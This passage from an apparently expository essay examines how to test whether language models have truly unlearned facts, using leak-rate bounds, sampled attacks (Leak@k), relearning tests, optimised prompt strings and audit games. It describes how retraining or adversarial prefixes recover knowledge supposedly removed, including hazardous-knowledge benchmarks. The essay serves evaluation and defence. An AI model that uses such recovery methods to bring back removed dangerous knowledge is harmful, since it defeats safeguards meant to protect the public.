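A model can pass some of these tests and fail others without contradiction. Microsoft's Harry Potter model scored close to zero for familiarity with the books, but Lynch and colleagues found about as much knowledge of them in its internal activity as in the original model's. Conversely, Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that predictors trained on a model's activations recover little after representation misdirection, although some prompts still elicit the information.

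### What a thousand clean answers show

Testing can't prove that a model will never name *Carrie*, because a test covers only some of the possible prompts. It can disprove the claim if the model names *Carrie* even once. Otherwise, it can only put an upper limit on how often the model does so.

Suppose a tester draws questions at random from a large pool and asks each in a fresh conversation. If the model leaks on a share $p$ of such trials, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when

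$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

After 1,000 trials without a leak, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.3%. A service that answered a million such questions could still leak about 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a leak. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a standard bound of this kind, which also works when some of the samples leak.

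The limit applies only to questions like those in the pool. In the Challenger experiment, indirect questions recovered many facts that direct ones had missed, so even if the direct questions had recovered nothing, that would have been little evidence about what other questions could recover. Asking fifty questions in twenty wordings each also doesn't give 1,000 independent trials. The limit further assumes that questions are drawn at random, which an attacker won't do.

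A model's answers also vary by chance. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, but most unlearning tests always take the likeliest one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead sample $k$ answers to each question and keep the worst:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the $j$th answer reveals. On three benchmarks, this measure rose sharply with $k$ for almost every method. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. When one unlearned model always took the most likely token, it answered that the BBC wasn't responsible for external sites. When the researchers sampled 64 answers from it, at least one gave the correct number, 669.

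A model retrained without the removed data also produced 669 in at least one of its 64 answers. It may have guessed a number close to 666, or the remaining data may have mentioned the change. Either way, the model meets the retraining standard by definition but fails a rule that no sample may contain the answer. Testers therefore need to know how often a model that never saw the fact would get it right.

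In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) judge forgetting as SUITE does, by the worst result over many rewordings of a question. They also ask each rewording with unrelated questions and answers placed before it. On their dataset, testing this way raised the measured knowledge of unlearned models by up to 43% compared with asking each question once. Many rewordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so they chose questions whose answers are specific names, dates and places.

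### Building the questions from a graph of facts

Randomly sampling test questions can't reveal whether a model retains facts that the question pool doesn't cover. MUSE is a common benchmark that tests whether models have forgotten a set of news articles or books. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that MUSE's 100 questions cover 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books.

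To build a pool of questions, their own system, LUCID, first turns the forget set and the retain set each into a graph, in which each link is a triplet such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts). It then deletes from the forget graph every triplet that also appears in the retain graph. Finally, a language model writes questions about each remaining triplet, using the passage the triplet came from.

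About a third of the facts were shared. Removing them shrank the news graph from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the books graph from 41,123 to 27,254. Leaving them in made the models look worse at forgetting, raising one measure of overlap with the correct answers from 19.7% to 26.1%. LUCID produced 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books from the remaining facts. Jiang and colleagues report about a thousand times as many leaks as earlier tests found, but they also asked roughly 700 to 1,100 times as many questions, so the increase doesn't mean the models leaked at a much higher rate.

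As with the professors in *DUSK*, excluding shared facts from the target suits someone who wants a document deleted, but not someone who wants a fact about themselves removed from the model. An auditor has to decide whether the target includes shared facts before LUCID can build the right questions.

LUCID also removes a fact only if its subject, relation and object match exactly. Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation, because the same triplet can mean different things in different contexts. Exact matching will also miss a fact that several retained documents together imply but none states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for such implied facts by extracting related facts from the unlearned model and having other language models judge whether the removed fact can be inferred from them. By this test, unlearning methods were often much less effective than they had seemed.

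### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Relearning tests are meant to detect knowledge that questioning doesn't reveal. A tester briefly trains the unlearned model on a small amount of data and measures how much of the target comes back. If the model has only suppressed the target, it should recover more than the new data could have taught it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relearning as a common way to check robustness.

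When further training makes an unlearned model produce the target knowledge again, it is hard to tell whether the training recovered that knowledge or taught it anew. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, tests it by training the unlearned model on the forget set itself. A model that had never seen the facts in that set would learn some of them from this training, so the result can't show how much knowledge survived unlearning.

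Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could answer from general knowledge. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, someone who studied the weights would learn nothing about which year was correct.

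Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test estimates it. Deeb and Roger divided a set of facts, in one case the dates of twentieth-century events, into five groups of 157. They chose the facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. They made a model forget all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. If retraining on some dates brings back others, the model must still have had them.

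The researchers retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then compared their accuracy on the fifth group. With all three unlearning methods, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the original's accuracy on facts learned in its original training. On invented birthdays that the researchers had added, two of the methods kept recovery below 35%. Benchmarks built on invented people may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for real people.

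A good result on this test doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even though they were all still there.

### Independent facts

The test works only if the two groups of facts are independent, and whether they are is itself a question of individuation. Suppose the retraining data states that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and the test question is who Wyatt's mother is. A model that answers "Camila" may have recovered a hidden fact or inferred it from the two it has just learned. To rule out inference, the tester must already know which facts bear on which others. An atomist can treat many facts about King as independent, but a strict holist can't treat any two facts as independent.

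In practice, the tester needs only a weaker kind of independence, under which the retraining facts don't help a model answer questions about test facts it never learned. Even this weaker independence can fail unexpectedly. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model predated the dataset, so it could not have already learned any of the answers, but its accuracy on the second set still rose significantly, presumably because the questions shared patterns that helped it pick the right answers.

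A tester can check for this by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the target. Such a model is easy to find when the facts are invented. For real facts, someone has to train one, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered data.

Requiring independence also limits what the test can cover. Deeb and Roger say that it doesn't work for capabilities such as coding, because a skill is hard to divide into independent parts. They also had to drop the WMDP benchmark questions that tested skills. The test suits a list of unrelated dates much better than a concept, because the facts that make up a concept are usually related.

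Prompts can supply answers too. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which a search algorithm found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on a multiple-choice test to about 55% when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry at most roughly 1,500 bits of information ($100 \times \log_2 32{,}000$). Picking the right one of four answers takes two bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore in principle have contained the answers, though this calculation doesn't show that it did. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues tuned a string on a model that had memorised the test, and that string raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

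The score also depends on how testers read the model's answers. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the testers looked at which letter it favoured, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Later results from relearning tests

Some newer methods are much more resistant to retraining. Singh and colleagues removed facts about five historical topics from a small Llama model and then trained it on unrelated data. This training raised the share of facts the model could give from 2% to 51% after GradDiff, but only from 0% to 3% after JensUn, their own method. Training on the retain set instead brought the JensUn model to 23%, or to only 3% when they had unlearned for twice as long. When they retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten facts about two of the topics, its score on the other three was 5% after 200 steps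 and 15% after 1,000.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the design of Deeb and Roger and offered an explanation for the failures. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the activations along the few dominant directions, which many facts share, so training on some facts easily reverses the change for others. They estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as

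$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it will reverse only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

On the set of dated events, the original model scored 68.4%. Representation misdirection lowered this to 33.0%, but retraining on other dates brought it back to 64.3%. When the researchers combined representation misdirection with two techniques that avoid the dominant directions, the model scored 31.7% before retraining and 33.7% after it. That version lost some general knowledge, and its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 57.2%. A combination based on another method kept MMLU at 63.8%, and retraining raised its score on the dates from 25.9% to 30.9%.

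These results show that 88% recovery isn't inevitable, but the dates could still be in the model. Xiao and colleagues tested only some of the ways knowledge can return, so they warn against treating unlearning as a complete safety guarantee.

### Networks small enough to read

These tests would be easier to judge if we knew what the model contained. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks so small that a person can see in the first layer's weights which concepts they have learned. Each network receives a row of inputs that are on or off, and it must answer "yes" if every input in at least one of several groups is on. The researchers count each group, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, as a concept.

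They made networks forget one group in three ways: gradient ascent, task arithmetic, and distillation, which trains a second network to copy the first on data that leaves out that group. They then trained each network further and counted how many passes through the data it needed to recognise the forgotten group 80% of the time. The table gives median counts. The distance compares the weights that encoded the group before and after forgetting, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one.

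| Method | Distance from old encoding | Retrained on the target | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on the other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes (54% of networks never recovered) |
| Task arithmetic | 0.004 | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 passes | Never recovered | Never recovered |

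"Never" means not within 60 passes. Gradient ascent had left the old encoding almost untouched, even though the network no longer recognised the group at all. Further training on the other groups often made the network recognise the removed one again. When this happened after task arithmetic, the researchers found that the weights had moved almost straight back towards their values before the method changed them.

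Speed of relearning the target was weak evidence of whether the old encoding was gone. Networks that still had the encoding needed 7 or 10 passes and those without it needed 17, a difference that would be hard to interpret without reading the weights. Retraining on the other groups separated the methods better, but it still failed to reveal the encoding in many networks. More than half of those treated with gradient ascent did not recover, although the encoding was still visible in their weights.

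The distance is also limited as evidence of absence, because a network could represent the same group with different weights. For the distilled networks, the better evidence is that their training data did not include the target. These networks have only two layers and sharply defined concepts, so the study can show how a relearning test may mislead, but not how often that happens in a language model.

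### Comparing with a retrained model

If the target is a set of documents, the retrained model provides a definite standard, and removal can be tested with a guessing game. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, randomly split some batches of data into two halves. They train a model on data that includes one half but not the other, then make it unlearn the half it saw. A guesser who sees the final model must then say which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning worked, the guesser should do little better than chance.

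*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, shows how a test's error rates can refute a claimed guarantee. Suppose the test tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. If $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which it mistakes each kind for the other, a method that meets the standard for given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ must satisfy

$$a + e^{\varepsilon}\, b \;\geq\; 1 - \delta$$

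The earlier example about *Carrie* used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. With those values, if a test is wrong only 10% of the time in each direction, the left side is about 0.21 and the right side is 0.99, so the claim is false.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use their guesser's score to calculate a minimum value for $\varepsilon$. The minimum was very small for methods with a mathematical proof, but it often exceeded 50 for methods without one, including gradient ascent. A value that high allows some outcomes to be more than $10^{21}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. A high minimum refutes the claim, but a low one may only mean that the guesser was poor. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

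### What should the model say instead?

Gradient ascent makes an existing answer less likely without specifying what should replace it, whereas ordinary training gives the model an answer to imitate. Critics object that unlearning is therefore ill-defined, and some results support them. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that repeated words such as "always" after gradient ascent. It also describes "spurious unlearning", in which standard metrics indicate success although the model has only reworded the answer.

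Singh and colleagues accepted the objection and trained the model to say "No idea". "Don't know that" worked about as well. The refusals spread very little to related questions that the model should still answer. Of 4,000 answers to such questions, 4.2% were refusals or nonsense.

The objection has a different answer for deletion, because the standard already specifies the replacement. The model should respond as a retrained model would, with the same range of likely answers. Eldan and Russinovich tried to approximate this for Harry Potter with generic predictions. A retrained model would sometimes guess, so a model that always says "No idea" about King could fail this standard even if King is satisfied. A plausible guess could also meet the standard but be unwelcome, for instance if the model invents a home address that belongs to someone else.

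On the conditional analysis of capability, a model that refuses a task hasn't tried it, so when the target is a skill, a refusal is no evidence that the model would fail if it tried. Testers have to decide in advance which replacement outputs are acceptable. Otherwise, they will count both nonsense and refusals as forgetting.

### What a developer could truthfully certify

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper first released in February 2025, explains why successful unlearning has become hard to measure. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of a particular data point, which researchers could define exactly and, for some models, achieve exactly. Removing a concept is harder to define because a concept is spread over many documents and developers want to keep closely related knowledge. They also want the removal to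 withstand people who can write any prompt or alter the weights. Comparison models are expensive to train, and a model's failure to produce information doesn't show that the information is gone. The paper recommends that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower problems with formal definitions.

The same advice suits developers. Nobody can currently certify that a large language model has lost its concept of Stephen King, but a developer could truthfully make several narrower statements:

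- **About the data.** The developer excluded a specified set of documents before training. Records can support this, but it doesn't show what the model learned from other documents.
- **About the method.** The unlearning procedure has a proven guarantee, with stated values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Most such proofs assume a simpler kind of training problem than a neural network presents, though a few recent ones don't.
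- **About behaviour.** In 1,000 independent trials, with questions drawn at random from a published pool and answers sampled as they would be in normal use, the model never revealed a listed fact. The leak rate for that pool is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.
- **About relearning.** After a stated amount of training on some of the removed facts, the model's accuracy on others rose by a stated amount, compared with the rise in a model that never knew them.

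Feng and colleagues would also ask testers to state how much information their prompts or retraining could have put into the model, and to report leaks separately for each format, such as multiple choice and free writing. For a dangerous skill, the statement also needs to include how the testers got the model to try and what tools and documents they gave it.

A statement about behaviour also applies only to the weights the developer tested. Training on unrelated data can bring back removed knowledge, so even a harmless update can make the statement out of date. A developer who controls the model can retest it after each update, but one who has published the weights can't retest other people's copies. That developer can only report how much knowledge came back under the kinds of retraining it tried.
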